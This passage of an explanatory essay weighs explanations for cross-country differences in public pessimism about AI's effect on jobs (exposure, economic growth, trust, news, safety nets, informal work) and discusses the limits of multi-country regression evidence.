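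Families can also depend on exposed jobs abroad. Money sent home by workers makes up about 25% of GDP in Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, and more than 80% of it comes from the United States. Murugan and colleagues found that counting this income substantially raises these countries' exposure.

The size of the effect is another problem. Office and other knowledge work accounts for 61% of employment in the United States and 14% in India. If people in such jobs were 15 points more likely than other workers to expect fewer jobs (the same invented figure as before), the larger share of these jobs in the United States would raise the American percentage among workers by about seven points relative to India's. Exposure could have a larger effect if office workers' fears spread to everyone else, but nobody has measured that.

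Comparing men and women would help test whether exposure drives pessimism. Women's jobs are more exposed than men's in 126 of the 138 countries where Murugan and colleagues could compare the two, but less exposed in India and Pakistan, where more women work in farming and household businesses. If exposure does drive pessimism, women who express a view should be more pessimistic than men in most countries but less pessimistic in India and Pakistan.

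### Growth and hope

People who have watched living standards rise may expect new technology to raise them further. A mother in Lagos whose children have more schooling and better phones than she had might see AI as one more improvement, while a father in Manchester who doubts that his children will ever afford a house may assume that someone else will get the benefits. This explanation holds only if people in poorer countries have had a better recent experience of growth, that experience shapes their hopes for the future, and those hopes extend to AI.

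A related idea, leapfrogging, is proposed in a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries described by Economics Observatory. Workers in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for missing skills, while those in richer countries have established jobs that AI could displace.

*What is Work For?* (2026), based on surveys of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, gives this some support. British pessimism about the economy extended to views of AI. Indians were more optimistic, but 27% named AI-enabled automation as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade.

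Thais gave a similar combination of answers in the Ipsos survey. Optimism about the economy can explain this better than exposure can. Someone who has already moved from a farm to a factory to a delivery firm may expect to change jobs again and be better off for it.

South Koreans are gloomier about jobs than the Japanese, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that living through fast growth makes people hopeful. South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a lifetime, while Japan's economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s. One could reply that South Korea's growth has slowed and that memories of it no longer help, but a theory that counts both fast growth and its end as evidence can fit almost any country.

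Greece fits well, since its economy shrank by about a quarter after 2008 and unemployment passed 25%. The Philippines fits in part, since its economy has grown quickly and fewer than half of its people expect job losses, but its public is also the most worried in the ISSP survey. The link between parents' hopes for their children and their expectations of AI is still a conjecture in all four countries.

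### Trust in governments and companies

If software can do half of an office's work, the employer might take on more customers or dismiss half of the staff. The outcome people expect should depend on whether they trust employers and whether they trust the government to step in.

Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways trust could affect attitudes to AI. People who trust institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to manage it well, while people who think officials are corrupt or biased may welcome it as a cleaner alternative. *WEIRD Institutions and Consumers' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 31 Countries* also raises the second possibility, that people may prefer an algorithm's precision to inconsistent or corrupt decisions.

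Both seem plausible, which makes trust hard to use as an explanation, because either high or low trust could be the reason AI is popular in a country. Researchers could tell the two mechanisms apart by asking people whether they want AI to replace a particular institution, such as a court or a tax office. The World Values Survey doesn't include this question, so Flanders and Nungsari say their analysis can't identify either mechanism.

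The evidence is stronger for individuals than for countries. Flanders and Nungsari review earlier research that links negative attitudes to AI with distrust of corporations. Makridis found that American workers who felt cared for by their organisation were about six or seven percentage points less likely to fear displacement. If that difference held everywhere, a 30-point gap between two countries in the share of workers who felt cared for would account for only about two points of difference in fear.

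Ipsos cites trust in governments to regulate AI responsibly as one reason some publics are more nervous than others, and describes the United States as unusually low in trust and high in nervousness. But nervousness hardly differs between Ipsos's high-income and middle-income countries. Trust might therefore explain why Americans are more nervous than Germans, but not why richer publics are more pessimistic about jobs.

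Greeks and Japanese tend to report low trust in their governments, which again leaves the 19-point gap between them unexplained. The theory makes no clear prediction for South Korea and the Philippines, because low trust could push opinion in either direction. Lippert and her colleagues asked people in their 37 countries whether they trusted China, the United States or the European Union to regulate AI. Comparing each person's answer with what they expect to happen to jobs would test the theory directly, although trust in a foreign power is a poor substitute for trust in one's own government or employer.

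### The amount and tone of news

Explanations based on a country's wealth can't account for much of the seven-point rise that Pew Research Center found in the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs, because income per person, the mix of occupations and the unemployment system all change too slowly. News about AI and layoffs can change quickly and might explain the rise, as might improvements in AI itself.

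However, the cause of a change within one country may not explain the gap between countries. News can explain that gap only if people in richer countries see more coverage of AI, or gloomier coverage, and it has a lasting effect on them. Awareness figures, which measure how much people remember hearing about AI, support the idea that people in richer countries see more coverage, but they don't measure its tone. Battiston and colleagues detected no lasting effect of single political statements on policy preferences, though constant repetition might have more effect.

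News coverage may help explain why people in English-speaking countries are sceptical about AI. Australians, Canadians and Britons read many of the same stories about American technology companies, including news of layoffs. But English is also an official language in Nigeria and the Philippines, where fewer people expect job losses.

For news coverage to explain South Koreans' expectations of job loss, it would have to be alarming enough to persuade people who remember little of it. In Japan, coverage would have to be common but fairly reassuring. Greek coverage would have to be more alarming than Japan's, since Greeks had heard less and were more pessimistic. All of this is possible, and researchers could check it by classifying a sample of each country's news stories. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people's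 use of science news relates to their opinions of AI in 20 economies, but someone can follow science news closely and read nothing about layoffs.

### Safety nets

Richer countries generally give workers more protection when they lose their jobs. A Danish office worker can usually count on generous benefits and help with retraining, while one in Manila may have to rely on relatives. If this protection makes people less afraid of AI, people in richer countries should be less afraid.

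This runs in the wrong direction to explain the answers to Pew's question. Protection also affects how people feel about job losses more than how many they expect. A Danish worker might expect half of the country's office jobs to disappear and still not worry about it.

Protection may better explain differences among rich countries. In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), a survey of workers in nine countries, people were generally more positive than negative about how new technology affected their pay, safety and job security, but Americans were the most pessimistic. *What is Work For?* found that Americans were also more likely than people in the other three countries in that study to emphasise self-reliance over public insurance. Danes were the most satisfied with their jobs (82%), which is a reason for caution, since satisfied workers may be calm about AI whatever benefits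 they could claim.

Publics with weaker unemployment protection are not consistently more pessimistic about jobs. Unemployment benefits are generally lower or shorter in Australia, South Korea, the United States and Greece than in France, and all four publics are more pessimistic than the French. But Hungary pays unemployment benefit for no more than three months, and only 50% of Hungarians expect fewer jobs. Japan's benefits are modest too. In the Philippines, weak protection fits the high level of worry but not the relatively low share who expect job losses.

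### Jobs that don't exist to be lost

Many workers in middle-income countries sell food on the street, farm family land or do odd jobs without a contract, so they have no employer who could replace them with AI. When a pollster asks whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, a street vendor may think of the few formal jobs in town, which she never expected to get. She might hope AI will create more of them.

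This informal work only partly overlaps with work that has low exposure to AI. For example, AI can do the informal work of a freelance translator paid in cash, but it can't do most of the formal work of a nurse on a permanent contract. Murugan and colleagues report that farming accounts for 35% of employment in India and 0.4% in the United States, but a full test would need figures on contracts and employers as well as occupations.

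Nigeria fits the explanation, with a large informal economy and the most hopeful public in Pew's survey. But if not having an employer protected people from pessimism, Greeks and South Koreans should be less pessimistic than the Japanese, who are far less likely to be self-employed. They are more pessimistic. Self-employed people in rich countries may be in a different position, since a Greek accountant with her own office can lose her clients to software.

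Informal work is very common in the Philippines, which could explain why so many people there are unsure about the number of jobs. It doesn't easily explain why so many worry that machines will take over human work, unless their worry is about the formal jobs they hope their children will get.

A shortage of workers may affect expectations as much as a shortage of jobs. Japan's workforce is ageing and shrinking, and employers who can't find staff may see AI as a way to fill vacancies, which would explain Japan's low figure. But South Korea's population is ageing even faster, and its public is the most pessimistic.

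### What multi-country regressions can separate

These explanations overlap, so researchers use regression to estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. A model for both people and countries looks like this:

person's answer = constant + effects of the person's own traits + effect of the country's GDP per person + other country differences + other personal differences

The first set of effects comes from comparing people within countries, which avoids the ecological fallacy. The effect of GDP comes from comparing countries, so its precision depends mostly on how many countries there are. Flanders and Nungsari's data cover 40,960 people but only 24 countries. Interviewing ten times as many people in each country would make the estimates of individual effects much more precise but barely improve the estimate for GDP.

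| Number of countries | Smallest correlation that is statistically significant |
|---|---|
| 4 (*What is Work For?*) | 0.95 |
| 20 (Rice and Wu) | 0.44 |
| 24 (Flanders and Nungsari) | 0.40 |
| 31 (*WEIRD Institutions*) | 0.36 |
| 37 (Lippert) | 0.33 |

The thresholds apply to a simple correlation between two national figures, and each extra factor that researchers control for makes the test harder.

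Most regressions link national wealth to less positive views of AI. In the 14,000-worker study, which has the outcome closest to Pew's, workers in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. *WEIRD Institutions* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) found less trust in AI, and less expectation that it would change things, in countries with higher incomes and more education. Democracy and being Western were also associated with less positive perceptions, both alone and combined with the other factors.

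In the older Ipsos survey, by contrast, highly educated individuals were more optimistic about AI than people without a college education. Yet countries with more educated populations are more sceptical. A government that concluded from the national results alone that sending more people to university would turn them against AI would be committing the ecological fallacy.

Individual traits do not seem to fully explain the differences between countries. According to Flanders and Nungsari, Wang's 2025 analysis of 20 countries found that both individual and national factors matter. In their own study, Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values, excluding attitudes to AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups. Most of the disagreement was within these groups, between people with similar values.

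None of these studies uses Pew's question about the number of jobs, so their results may not carry over to it.

Wealth and exposure are especially difficult to separate because they rise together. National income per person (on a logarithmic scale) accounts for 77% of the variation in exposure across countries, and the share of white-collar jobs accounts for 91%. Because of the 77% overlap, separating the effects of income and exposure with data from 37 countries is about as hard as measuring the effect of one alone with data from nine.

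Murugan and colleagues had this problem with a different outcome, how much people use Claude. Across 114 countries, exposure on its own strongly predicted use, but once they controlled for national income and the share of white-collar jobs, its estimated effect was close to zero, with a very wide margin of error. Public opinion surveys cover far fewer countries, so a regression on Pew's data would be even less able to show whether Americans are more pessimistic than Mexicans because they are richer or because more of them work in offices.

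Studying migrants could help show whether expectations of job loss depend on people's surroundings or on their education and occupation. A Filipino bookkeeper who moves to Athens keeps her education and occupation but encounters different news, labour laws and conversations. If her expectations came to resemble those of Greek bookkeepers, context would be the likely cause. People who migrate are often more hopeful than those who stay, so researchers would have to survey them before they left as well as after they arrived.
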